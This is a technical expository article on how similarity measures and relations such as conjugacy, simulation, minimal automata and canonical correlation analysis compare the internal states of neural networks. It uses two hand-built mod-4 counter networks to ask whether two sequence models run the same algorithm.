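# Comparing population codes across neural networks: representational and dynamical similarity methods, and whether they can show that two sequence models run the same algorithm

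## Comparing two networks when their units do not match

An artificial neural network turns inputs into outputs by passing numbers through many simple units, each of which holds one number, its activation, at any moment. Two networks can learn the same task to the same accuracy and still have very different activations. Researchers in neuroscience, cognitive science and machine learning have developed methods for comparing the internal activity of systems despite such differences. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys all three fields and calls the subject representational alignment. The methods are mostly called similarity measures, and each one takes the internal activity of two systems in response to the same inputs and returns a score.

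People often want such a score to tell them something about the algorithm. Behaviour alone will not do that, because different algorithms can produce the same output. Muttenthaler and colleagues give the example of quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same sorted list. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pairs a small recurrent network with a feed-forward chain. At the delay at which the two respond, their output probabilities are identical for every input, although their internal causal wiring differs. No number of trials that set the input and read that output can separate them, but recording one interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Comparing algorithms therefore requires looking inside the networks and deciding what to compare between them.

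### Hidden states

A sequence model is a network that reads inputs one after another and produces outputs. Its hidden state is the vector of its internal activations at one point in the sequence. In a recurrent network this vector is also the memory. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, write one layer of a linear recurrent network as

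$$H_t = A(x_t)\,H_{t-1} + B(x_t), \qquad y_t = \mathrm{dec}(H_t, x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, the matrix $A(x_t)$ transforms the old state, $B(x_t)$ adds new content, and the decoder "dec" computes the output $y_t$. Anything the layer retains about earlier inputs must be stored in $H_{t-1}$. Nonlinear recurrent networks replace the first equation with a more general function of $H_{t-1}$ and $x_t$.

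A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has no single vector of this kind. It passes every token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers, and attention at each layer lets a position use information from earlier positions. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, write $h_{t,l}$ for the hidden state at token $t$ after layer $l$. A hundred tokens and twelve layers give 1,200 hidden states, and the computation can run across both tokens and layers. Anyone who compares a transformer with a recurrent network must first choose which hidden states to use, and the choice can change the result.

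### Two networks that count to four

Two small hand-built recurrent networks illustrate the difficulty. Both receive one tick per step and must output the number of ticks so far modulo 4.

The ring network has two units. It starts at $(1,0)$, and every tick turns the state by a quarter circle, so that the counts 0, 1, 2, 3 correspond to $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,-1)$. A fourth tick brings it back to the start. The one-hot network has four units, of which exactly one is on: $(1,0,0,0)$ for count 0, $(0,1,0,0)$ for count 1, and so on. Every tick moves the 1 along by one place, and from the last place back to the first. In the notation above, $B$ is zero for both networks and $A$ is a fixed matrix:

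$$A_{\text{ring}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{one-hot}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&1\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

To produce the output, each decoder finds which of its four stored states is nearest to the current state. Both networks count correctly as long as the ticks continue.

The ring network uses a construction from *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025), which proves that a one-layer linear recurrent model can count to any modulus by multiplying a single complex number by a fixed rotation at each step. For modulus 4 the factor is $i$, and the ring network does this multiplication in two real coordinates. The one-hot network is based on a construction by Marvin Minsky that *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (2023) extends to language models. In that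 construction, the hidden state has one entry for every combination of a machine state and the last symbol read. Ticks are the only symbol here, so four entries are enough.

The units of the two networks do not match one to one. As the count runs through 0, 1, 2, 3, the first ring unit takes the values 1, 0, −1, 0 and the second takes 0, 1, 0, −1. Each one-hot unit is 1 at a single count and 0 at the other three. The first ring unit correlates at 0.82 with the one-hot unit for count 0, at −0.82 with the unit for count 2, and at zero with the other two. Two one-hot units are therefore equally strongly correlated with it, and neither matches it exactly. Any one-to-one pairing also leaves two one-hot units without a partner.

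### Population codes and the activation matrix

Neither ring unit encodes the count by itself. When the first unit is at 0, the count may be 1 or 3, and only the second unit's value distinguishes them. This is a small population code, in which units carry information jointly rather than individually. The term comes from neuroscience, where the usual example is the visual cortex. Each neuron there responds most strongly around one preferred orientation of a visual stimulus. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* describes how the whole population's responses, plotted with one axis per neuron, fall on a ring that mirrors the circular variable.

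Neuroscientists came to this view gradually. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes how the older "neuron doctrine", which held that each neuron detects its own feature, became hard to defend in associative and motor areas of the brain. Single units in artificial networks can be just as misleading. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite work on the language model BERT in which neurons appeared to encode song titles on one dataset and dates of historical events on another.

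The raw material for comparing populations is the activation matrix, which Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, define as a table with one row per input and one column per unit. For a sequence model a row can equally be a time point. The two counters, with rows for counts 0 to 3, give

$$X_{\text{ring}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\ 0&1\\ -1&0\\ 0&-1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X_{\text{one-hot}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

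Each network's activity can be written as a table with one row per tick and one column per unit. The rows of the two tables correspond because both networks ran for the same number of ticks, but the columns do not, and the tables have different numbers of them. Geometric measures compare how the rows of each table lie relative to one another. They ignore the order of the rows in time, so shuffling the rows of both tables in the same way does not change the score. Dynamical measures need that order because they compare the rules that carry one state to the next. They build on the practice of treating a population as a dynamical system with one degree of freedom per neuron. *Data-driven reduced modeling of neural dynamics* explains that this approach remains informative even when no single neuron's response makes sense by itself.

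### Why units and circuits fail to line up

One might suspect that the counters fail to match only because somebody designed them that way. Trained networks have the same problem, and part of the reason is plain algebra. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, catalogue the changes one can make to a transformer's weights without altering any output. A feed-forward layer computes

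$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $\phi$ acts on each unit separately. Reorder the rows of $W_1$ and $b_1$, reorder the columns of $W_2$ to match, and the layer computes exactly what it did before. With $h$ units there are $h!$ such orderings, and nothing in the task favours one over another. Inside an attention head there is even more freedom, since only certain products of weight matrices affect the result and any invertible change of basis between the factors cancels out.

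The residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, permits a change of a different kind: one can rotate it as a whole. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the short derivation. Take a block $F(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$ and a rotation matrix $Q$, for which $Q^\top Q = I$. Replace $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ by $QW_{\text{out}}$. If the new block receives the rotated state $Qx$, it computes

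$$Q\,W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Q x) = Q\,F(x),$$

which is the old result in rotated coordinates. The rotation cancels before the nonlinearity $\sigma$ and comes back after it. The normalisation step between blocks needs some care. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which no rotation changes. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean across units, and that singles out one direction in the space. *SliceGPT* (2024), the source of the rotation result, deals with this by folding the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, after which rotations are free again. The seventeenth coordinate of a residual stream is therefore an axis that one could exchange for almost any other direction without anyone noticing from the outputs.

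In practice, two trained networks are not relabelled copies of each other, although symmetry alone would allow it. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) correlated every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models with different random starting weights, using 100 million tokens. Only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that were consistently active on the same inputs. Switching such neurons off raised the prediction error significantly in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five such models, but a comparison based on them leaves out at least 95% of the neurons. The low figure may be due more to comparing individual neurons than to differences in what the models have learned. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) notes that many neurons respond to several unrelated things,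 and that features extracted from the neurons' joint activity with sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that re-express a hidden state as a few active features out of many) look much more alike from model to model.

Circuits, the small sets of components that carry out a task, may match across networks whose individual neurons do not, though their sizes can vary. To measure circuits in 30 recurrent networks that had all learned parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones) with 100% accuracy, He and colleagues replaced the activations of a set of units with those from a different input and checked whether the output followed the replacement. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. GPT-2 models that differed only in random seed needed two or three attention heads for the same language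 task, at a threshold of 95%.

Some of this variation comes from the notion of a circuit rather than from the networks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares two standard methods for finding circuits on the same model and task. Of the components that at least one method found, only 23% were found by both, and for individual neurons the share was 16%. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that several groups of neurons in one pretrained model can each suffice for the same job. If circuits found in the same network do not reliably match, a mismatch between circuits from two networks is weak evidence that the networks work differently.

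A worse difficulty is that parts can fail to match whether or not the networks share an algorithm. The networks in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) learned to multiply the elements of a mathematical group. Networks trained from different random seeds encoded the elements with different families of matrices, and with different numbers of families, but they all followed the same general procedure. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) therefore classifies the result as "weak universality". By contrast, the transformers that Li and colleagues trained to track objects through a series of reshufflings learned different algorithms. Some combined neighbouring reshufflings in ever longer groups, layer by layer. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, then computed the rest of the final arrangement. In some cases, only the order of the training data determined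 which algorithm a network learned. The second group tended to generalise less well to long sequences, so the difference was not just one of labelling.

### What a measure leaves out

If units do not correspond, a comparison has to disregard which unit is which, and perhaps a good deal more. The technical term is invariance: a change to a network's activations that leaves a measure's score unchanged. In symbols, Klabunde and colleagues call a measure $m$ invariant to a group of transformations if

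$$m(R, R') = m(\varphi(R), \varphi'(R'))$$

for all activation matrices $R$ and $R'$ and all transformations $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$ in the group. They list these main groups:

| Transformation | Effect on the activation matrix | Distances between rows | Angles between rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | reorders the columns | kept | kept |
| Rotation or reflection | $R \mapsto RQ$ with $Q^\top Q = I$ | kept | kept |
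| Uniform scaling | $R \mapsto aR$ with $a > 0$ | all multiplied by $a$ | kept |
| Translation | adds the same vector to every row | kept | generally changed |
| Invertible linear map | $R \mapsto RA$ with $A$ invertible | generally changed | generally changed |
| Affine map | an invertible linear map plus a translation | generally changed | generally changed |

Rotations and reflections include permutations of the units, and invertible linear maps include all of these as well as uniform scaling. A measure that is unchanged by a larger group of transformations detects fewer differences between networks.

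One argument for making a similarity measure invariant to all invertible linear maps is that the next layer can undo them. That layer multiplies the activations $X$ by weights $W$, and since $XW = (XA)(A^{-1}W)$, it can compensate for any invertible map $A$ by changing its weights. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, accept this but reject the conclusion. They prove that when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and the rows of $X$ are linearly independent, a measure with this invariance returns the same score whatever the activations are. The one-hot network has four inputs and four units, so such a measure could not distinguish its code from any other four linearly independent states. They add that gradient descent is sensitive to such maps, and that networks trained from different random starts tend to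 agree on which directions carry the most variance, information that such a measure discards. They recommend invariance to rotation and uniform scaling instead.

Ignoring rotations is a sensible default, but not a neutral one. It suits a transformer's residual stream, where rotation is an exact symmetry of the network. In a feed-forward layer with the common GELU nonlinearity, Theus and colleagues find only permutation symmetries, so a measure that ignores rotations there also ignores differences that the nonlinearity is sensitive to. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark", and rotation would destroy the meaning of those axes.

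The choice of measure can determine whether two networks count as similar. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine one system with signal A in 99% of its neurons and signal B in 1%, and a second system with the shares swapped. The systems are identical under linear regression from one to the other, since each contains everything the other does. But they are very different under representational similarity analysis, which compares distances between the responses to different inputs, since most of their activity serves different purposes. Both results are correct because the methods measure different things, and choosing one means taking a view on whether the amount of activity devoted to a signal matters.

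The two counters are not equivalent under any group in the table. In the one-hot network, any two states lie $\sqrt{2}$ apart. In the ring network, neighbouring counts lie $\sqrt{2}$ apart and opposite counts lie 2 apart, so no rotation or uniform scaling relates the two codes. No affine map takes the ring code to the one-hot code either, because affine maps preserve midpoints. On the ring, the midpoint between counts 0 and 2 is also the midpoint between counts 1 and 3, but in the one-hot code these midpoints differ. A linear map from four dimensions to two does take the one-hot code to the ring code. A lookup table with four entries converts either code into the other and turns the ring network's quarter rotation into the one-hot network's one-place shift.

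Whether the ring and one-hot networks count as alike therefore depends on which differences we ignore. In the following sections, we compute each measure on this pair to examine whether a high score shows that two networks run the same algorithm, and whether a low score rules it out. To answer either question, we first need a definition of "the same algorithm" that applies to both a rotating vector and a travelling 1.

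## What it means for two sequence models to run the same algorithm

The same question arose in cognitive science when researchers compared computer programs with minds. Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and the same functional architecture. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) argues that a transformer need not match a brain as closely as strong equivalence requires, and proposes a third grade between weak and strong. The ring and one-hot counters also belong between the two, because their weights differ but both step through a cycle of four states.

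Mathematicians have defined precise relations for this middle ground. Let $x$ now be the first network's hidden state and $u$ an input. The network starts at $x_0$, moves from $x$ to $F(x,u)$ when it receives $u$, and outputs $r(x)$. The second network has hidden state $y$, starts at $y_0$, moves from $y$ to $G(y,u)$, and outputs $s(y)$.

The weakest relation requires only that the two models give equal outputs on every input sequence. The two counters satisfy it, and so would a model that stores every past tick and recounts them all at each step. Each relation below implies equal outputs and adds a further condition.

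### Conjugacy

Conjugacy compares the update rules themselves. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, describe it as a relabelling $h$ that matches each state of one system to a state of the other, so that both systems follow the same trajectories under different names. They treat systems without inputs. For sequence models, the conditions are

$$h(F(x,u)) = G(h(x),u), \qquad r(x) = s(h(x)), \qquad h(x_0) = y_0$$

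for all states $x$ and inputs $u$. Updating and then relabelling must give the same state as relabelling and then updating. If the conditions hold, the second network is in state $h(x_t)$ whenever the first is in state $x_t$, so their outputs agree at every step.

The same $h$ has to work for every input. Suppose two machines each have four states in a ring and accept inputs $a$ and $b$. In the first machine, $a$ moves the state one place forward and $b$ moves it one place back. In the second, both inputs move the state one place forward. The identity map works as $h$ if the only input is $a$, and a reflection of the ring works if the only input is $b$. No single $h$ works for both inputs, so the machines are not conjugate.

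Conjugacy in the usual sense also requires $h$ to be continuous and to have a continuous inverse. Without this requirement, far too many systems would count as conjugate. Suppose one system halves a number at every step and another halves both coordinates of a point in the plane. Each has a single fixed point at zero, and every other state lies on an endless chain of halvings and doublings. The line and the plane contain equally many such chains, so pairing them off gives an $h$ that satisfies the first equation. That $h$ does not keep neighbouring states close together, and no continuous $h$ with a continuous inverse exists, because a line and a plane have different dimensions.

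For the counters there is a simple formula. If the ring network is in state $(a,b)$, let

$$h(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a^2+a,\; b^2+b,\; a^2-a,\; b^2-b\right), \qquad h^{-1}(p_0,p_1,p_2,p_3) = (p_0-p_2,\; p_1-p_3).$$

Count 1 is $(0,1)$ on the ring, and $h$ maps it to $(0,1,0,0)$. A tick turns $(0,1)$ into $(-1,0)$, which $h$ maps to $(0,0,1,0)$. In the one-hot network, a tick also turns $(0,1,0,0)$ into $(0,0,1,0)$. The other three counts work the same way. Four relabellings satisfy the update equation, since the cycle could begin at any of its four places, but only $h$ also satisfies the readout condition.

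The counters are therefore conjugate on the four states each one reaches, but not on their whole state spaces, which have two and four dimensions. The formula for $h^{-1}$ is compatible with the update rules even for four-dimensional states that never occur in counting, but the readouts can differ there. If a perturbation moves the one-hot network to $(0.9, 0, 0.8, 0.5)$, its decoder outputs 0, because the first entry is the largest. The corresponding ring state is $(0.1, -0.5)$, for which the ring decoder outputs 3. A claim of conjugacy must therefore specify the states it covers. Conjugacy on the reachable states is enough to predict normal operation, but someone who adds noise or edits hidden states also needs to know about the others.

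### One-way relations

A third counter has eight units and passes a 1 around all of them, but outputs the count modulo 4. The map that sends place $k$ to $k$ modulo 4 takes its states to those of the one-hot network and satisfies all three equations. The map has no inverse, because it sends both place 1 and place 5 to count 1. The two networks still produce equal outputs, because the argument for equal outputs does not require an inverse.

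Computer scientists have long used such one-way relations. *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (Milner, 1971) defines when one program simulates another and groups programs that simulate each other. This grouping ignores differences in how programs control the order of their steps and present their data, and Milner called the groups approximations to algorithms. Causal abstraction adds the requirement that the map also predict the effects of interventions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal abstraction to define what it takes to implement a computation.

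An unrestricted one-way map can perform the computation itself. For the model that stores every past tick, the map "count the stored ticks and take the remainder modulo 4" satisfies the equations perfectly, even though the stored state only lists the ticks and the map counts them. Philosophers know a more general version of this problem as the triviality arguments. Geiger and colleagues recount how these arguments convinced many that a system doesn't implement a model merely because some mapping makes the system's transitions emulate the model's. Two remedies are to restrict $h$, for example to linear maps or rotations, and to test the states by intervention, but the verdict then depends on the restriction or interventions one chooses.

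### Equal weights up to relabelling

The strictest relation in common use requires two networks to have the same weights after the units of one are reordered. Two such networks are conjugate, with the reordering as $h$. The counters show that conjugate networks need not be related in this way.

For some nonlinear networks, surprisingly, equal outputs already force equal weights. Albertini and Sontag, in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, proved this for recurrent networks in continuous time with a smooth nonlinearity $\sigma$ such as tanh. Leaving aside a negligible set of exceptional weights, if two such networks turn every input signal into the same output signal, they have the same number of units. Their weights also agree, up to reordering and, for odd functions like tanh, flipping the signs of units. The idea is visible in a single unit with input weight $b$ and output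 weight $c$. If another unit has weights $\bar b$ and $\bar c$ and

$$c\,\sigma(b\mu) = \bar c\,\sigma(\bar b\mu) \quad \text{for every } \mu,$$

then comparing first and third derivatives at zero gives $cb = \bar c\bar b$ and $cb^3 = \bar c\bar b^3$. Dividing one by the other yields $b^2 = \bar b^2$, so the weights agree up to sign. If $\sigma$ were linear, only the product $cb$ would be determined. Albertini and Sontag, in *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, extend the result to discrete time and arbitrary starting states, provided that any two different states of a network eventually produce different outputs for some input.

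Networks trained on the same task commonly end up with different weights. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes exactly equal outputs for all real-valued input signals. Trained networks typically agree only on the inputs that occur in the task, and often only after rounding, as when a decoder picks the nearest count. Their weights can also be a poor guide to their dynamics. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) finds that changing task complexity moves variation in weights and variation in dynamics in opposite directions.

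### What equal behaviour already determines

For two classes of machine, one can say exactly how much freedom remains once the behaviour is fixed. The first is finite automata. An automaton of this kind has finitely many states, a transition for every state and input symbol, and a set of accepting states. Its language is the set of strings that leave it in an accepting state. D'Souza (2018), in *Myhill-Nerode Theorem*, builds a canonical automaton directly from the language $L$ by treating two strings $v$ and $w$ as equivalent if

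$$vz \in L \iff wz \in L \quad \text{for every continuation } z.$$

The groups of equivalent strings are the states. If $L$ contains the tick sequences whose length is divisible by 4, one tick and five ticks are equivalent because the same continuations complete both. One tick and two ticks are not equivalent, because three more ticks complete only the first. There are four states in total. Any other automaton for $L$ without unreachable states can be turned into this one by merging certain states, such as places 1 and 5 in the eight-unit counter. The smallest automaton is therefore unique up to the names of its states, and Har-Peled (2020) notes that an algorithm can find it in polynomial time from any finite automaton for the language.

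The second class is linear systems, which have the form

$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k, \qquad y_k = Cx_k + Du_k.$$

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that input–output behaviour determines only the part of such a system that is both controllable (inputs can steer it) and observable (outputs reveal it). A system with no other part is minimal. De Schutter (2000), in *Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory*, states the uniqueness result: for any two minimal systems with the same behaviour, there is exactly one invertible matrix $T$ such that

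$$\tilde A = T^{-1}AT, \qquad \tilde B = T^{-1}B, \qquad \tilde C = CT, \qquad \tilde D = D.$$

The counters become linear systems if an initial pulse sets the starting state and a linear readout replaces the decoder. Suppose the required output is the first coordinate of the ring network, which repeats the sequence 1, 0, −1, 0. The one-hot network produces this output by subtracting its third unit from its first, but it uses four dimensions where two are enough. For example, the state $(1,0,1,0)$ gives an output of zero forever. Removing the part that never affects the output leaves a two-dimensional system that differs from the ring network only by an invertible linear change of coordinates. If the required output is all four one-hot values, however, four dimensions are necessary, and no linear readout of the ring network can produce that output. The two counters have the same four states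 as automata but may have different minimal sizes as linear systems. The minimal machine therefore depends on the class of machines and the required outputs.

Within either class, two minimal machines with equal behaviour are always conjugate, so looking inside them cannot reveal a further difference in algorithm. Any remaining difference must lie in redundant states or in what happens outside the reachable states. According to *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (Casey, 1996), a recurrent network that performs a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mimic the states of the minimal machine. Two networks that solve the same finite-state task must therefore both contain that machine. Finding it in both confirms that they solve the task, but gives little evidence about whether they do so in the same way.

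*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studies how recurrent networks form a finite automaton as they learn to report the parity of a stream of bits. They do so by merging hidden states during training, and the recurrent update is essential because it lets a transition lead back to an earlier state. Transformers show similar merging in their attention patterns, but they do not fully generalise to parity strings of arbitrary length, and it is less clear how they could turn mergers into an algorithm.

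### Why no single relation fits every purpose

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* that none of these relations, nor any other, is the correct one. They consider only deterministic algorithms that do a bounded amount of work per step, reasoning that if no relation is correct for these algorithms, none is correct in general.

Their first examples are cases where competent people disagree about whether two algorithms are the same. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual modern version divides and keeps the remainder, while Euclid's own version subtracts repeatedly. For 6 and 21, the division version changes its state once, from $(6,21)$ to $(3,6)$, and then outputs 3. The subtraction version passes through $(6,15)$, $(6,9)$, $(6,3)$ and $(3,3)$ before it outputs 3. Most mathematicians call both the Euclidean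 algorithm, but conjugacy treats them as different because it matches steps one to one.

A relation can also be too coarse because it ignores what happens within a step. Blass and colleagues describe a decision tree that looks up seven values and a huge table that looks up all 63 values in the tree. Written as single-step programs, the two have the same states and transitions, and the difference in work appears only if the state records it. Similarly, if a researcher follows only the hidden state of a transformer's last layer from token to token, everything the earlier layers do falls inside one step. Li and colleagues found two algorithms for tracking reshuffled objects that differ in what successive layers compute, and such a comparison could miss this difference.

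In their view, whether two algorithms count as the same depends even more on purpose than on differences of opinion. Suppose one program computes $g(x)$ and another applies $f$ to the result. The combined program can store $g(x)$ in full, which is fast but uses a lot of memory, or recompute each character whenever $f$ needs it, which saves memory but takes longer. An engineer with a small device has to treat these as different algorithms, while a mathematician who only needs the idea for a proof may not care. Gurevich and Huggins (1998) had already drawn a similar conclusion in *Equivalence is in the Eye of the Beholder*.

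An equivalence relation must be transitive, meaning that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. "Essentially the same algorithm" seems not to be transitive, even for one person with one purpose. For example, one can sort a pile of exam papers by splitting it into stacks, sorting each stack by insertion, and merging the stacks. With one paper per stack this is mergesort, and with a single stack it is insertion sort. Making the stacks slightly larger looks like an implementation detail, but enough such changes turn mergesort into insertion sort. Similarity scores have the same problem when "close enough" counts as "the same", because a chain of close pairs can connect two networks that are far apart.

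The argument rules out an all-purpose definition of "the same algorithm", but it does not undermine conjugacy or the other precise relations. Conjugacy is transitive, because applying one relabelling after another gives a relabelling. Anyone who uses a theorem about conjugacy to claim that two models run "the same algorithm" must still explain why conjugacy suits the purpose at hand.

### Several algorithms in one network

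So far we have taken each network's update rule as given and asked only which differences to ignore. Researchers who interpret trained networks usually describe them with a simpler algorithm, and that description may not be unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for an exhaustive search.

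They first looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85. They then labelled the units of each circuit with logic gates, requiring every label to be consistent with the unit's activations and inputs. On average, a circuit had 535.8 valid labellings. In a second search, they started from two candidate formulas for XOR and looked for groups of units that behave like either formula's intermediate variables when activations from another run replace their own. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

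These totals overstate the variety of algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. But both formulas passed the test perfectly, so the algorithm was not unique either. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to four gates. Listing every explanation is impossible in large models, but the last few layers of a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

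The claim that two networks both implement algorithm P is weaker than it sounds, because each may also implement other algorithms. If network A implements P and Q, network B implements Q and R, and network C implements only R, then A shares an algorithm with B, and B with C, but A and C share none. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether having several valid explanations is a problem. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps to control it, even if others exist. Those who want a unique explanation need stricter criteria, such as accounting for every part of the network's state. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, preferring the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) tries to detect whether two models share an interpretation without first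 finding it.

### Certificates, false positives and false negatives

A similarity measure becomes a test once someone sets a threshold and counts every pair that scores above it as a match. Whether the result is correct depends on the relation the test is meant to detect. A false positive is a pair that passes without having that relation, and a false negative is a pair that has it but fails. A measure that ignores only rotations and uniform scaling cannot give the two counters a perfect score. Concluding that they differ would be a false negative if the relation is conjugacy on the reachable states, but correct if it is equality of weights.

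False positives are an old problem in this area. *Fool's Gold* describes how methods that extract finite automata from the hidden states of recurrent networks can return automata that the networks don't implement. One cause is sensitivity to the starting state, and another is that the methods measure continuous states in coarse, discrete steps.

A certificate is a result that guarantees, under stated assumptions, that the chosen relation holds. It gives no false positives among models that meet those assumptions, but it may give many false negatives. When the relation is equality of outputs, a short test can be a certificate if the number of states is known. D'Souza's procedure for merging states compares them on longer and longer continuations and needs at most as many rounds as there are states. Two counters with four states each have eight states in total, so if they agree for the first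 eight ticks, they will always agree. Without a limit on the number of states, agreement on any finite set of inputs does not prove agreement on longer ones.

Recurrent networks with real-valued states have no such limit in general. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of recurrent networks, whether their outputs agree on all strings. The proof takes an arbitrary computer program and builds a network whose output differs from that of a fixed, trivial network if and only if the program halts. An algorithm that could always decide whether two networks agree would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) extends this result to comparisons between a recurrent language model and a probabilistic finite automaton.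 An algorithm can still approximate the largest difference between the probabilities these two models assign to any string, provided that the network's probabilities sum to one over all finite strings.

These theorems rule out a method that settles every case, but a proof for a particular pair is still possible. For the counters, checking the formula for $h$ on four states proves that they are conjugate on those states, and therefore that their outputs will agree after any number of ticks.

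## Canonical correlation analysis and linear prediction between networks

The relabelling $h$ that proves the counters conjugate is nonlinear (it contains squares), and it was easy to find only because both networks are tiny and hand-built. For trained networks, researchers usually start with linear maps, which they can fit to thousands of units with a direct formula. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling published in 1936, finds a weighted sum of one network's units and a weighted sum of the other's that rise and fall together across inputs.

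*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced canonical correlation analysis (CCA) as a way to compare deep networks. The paper treats a unit as the list of its activations on $n$ inputs, a vector in $n$-dimensional space. A layer is then the subspace that contains all weighted sums of its units' vectors, and CCA measures the angles between two such subspaces.

### Computing the correlations

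Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two activation matrices. Centring subtracts each column's mean. Whitening then replaces the matrices by

$$Q_X = X(X^\top X)^{-1/2}, \qquad Q_Y = Y(Y^\top Y)^{-1/2},$$

whose columns have length 1 and are uncorrelated. The subspaces stay the same, but the matrices no longer record how strongly activity varies along each direction. If some units are redundant, the inverse does not exist and a pseudoinverse takes its place. The singular values of $Q_X^\top Q_Y$ are the canonical correlations $\rho_1 \ge \rho_2 \ge \dots$, all between 0 and 1.

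To see why, write the correlation between two weighted sums $Xw$ and $Ys$ as

$$\frac{w^\top X^\top Y s}{\|Xw\|\,\|Ys\|} = \frac{u^\top Q_X^\top Q_Y\, v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}, \qquad w = (X^\top X)^{-1/2}u, \quad s = (Y^\top Y)^{-1/2}v.$$

The maximum of the right-hand side is the top singular value of $Q_X^\top Q_Y$. Each later singular value is the highest correlation between sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier sums. The number of canonical correlations equals the number of linearly independent units in the smaller layer, and researchers usually report their mean or the mean of their squares.

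The ring network's two columns already have mean zero, so whitening only divides them by $\sqrt 2$. In the one-hot matrix, centring subtracts ¼ from every entry. The four centred columns add up to zero, which leaves three independent ones, and whitening with the pseudoinverse happens to change nothing further. The cross-product is

$$Q_{\text{ring}}^\top Q_{\text{one-hot}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1&0&-1&0\\ 0&1&0&-1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

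Its rows are perpendicular and have length 1, so both canonical correlations are 1. They must be, because a linear map ($h^{-1}$) takes the one-hot code to the ring code. CCA therefore gives the two codes a perfect score even though no invertible affine map relates them.

### Low-variance directions

Whitening gives low-variance directions of activity as much weight as high-variance ones, and trained layers have many low-variance directions that seem to be noise. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, compared layers during training with their final state. Directions that settled early stayed stable, but many of the correlations were still changing after performance had levelled off. An unweighted average of all the correlations makes two networks look less similar than they are in the directions that matter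 for the task.

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), the method of Raghu and colleagues, keeps only the highest-variance directions of each centred matrix, usually enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA to them. In an image classifier with a 512-unit layer, the top 25 directions that SVCCA found were enough for nearly the full accuracy without retraining.

Projection-weighted CCA, which Morcos and colleagues proposed, keeps every canonical correlation but weights it by how much of the layer's activity it accounts for:

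$$\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|.$$

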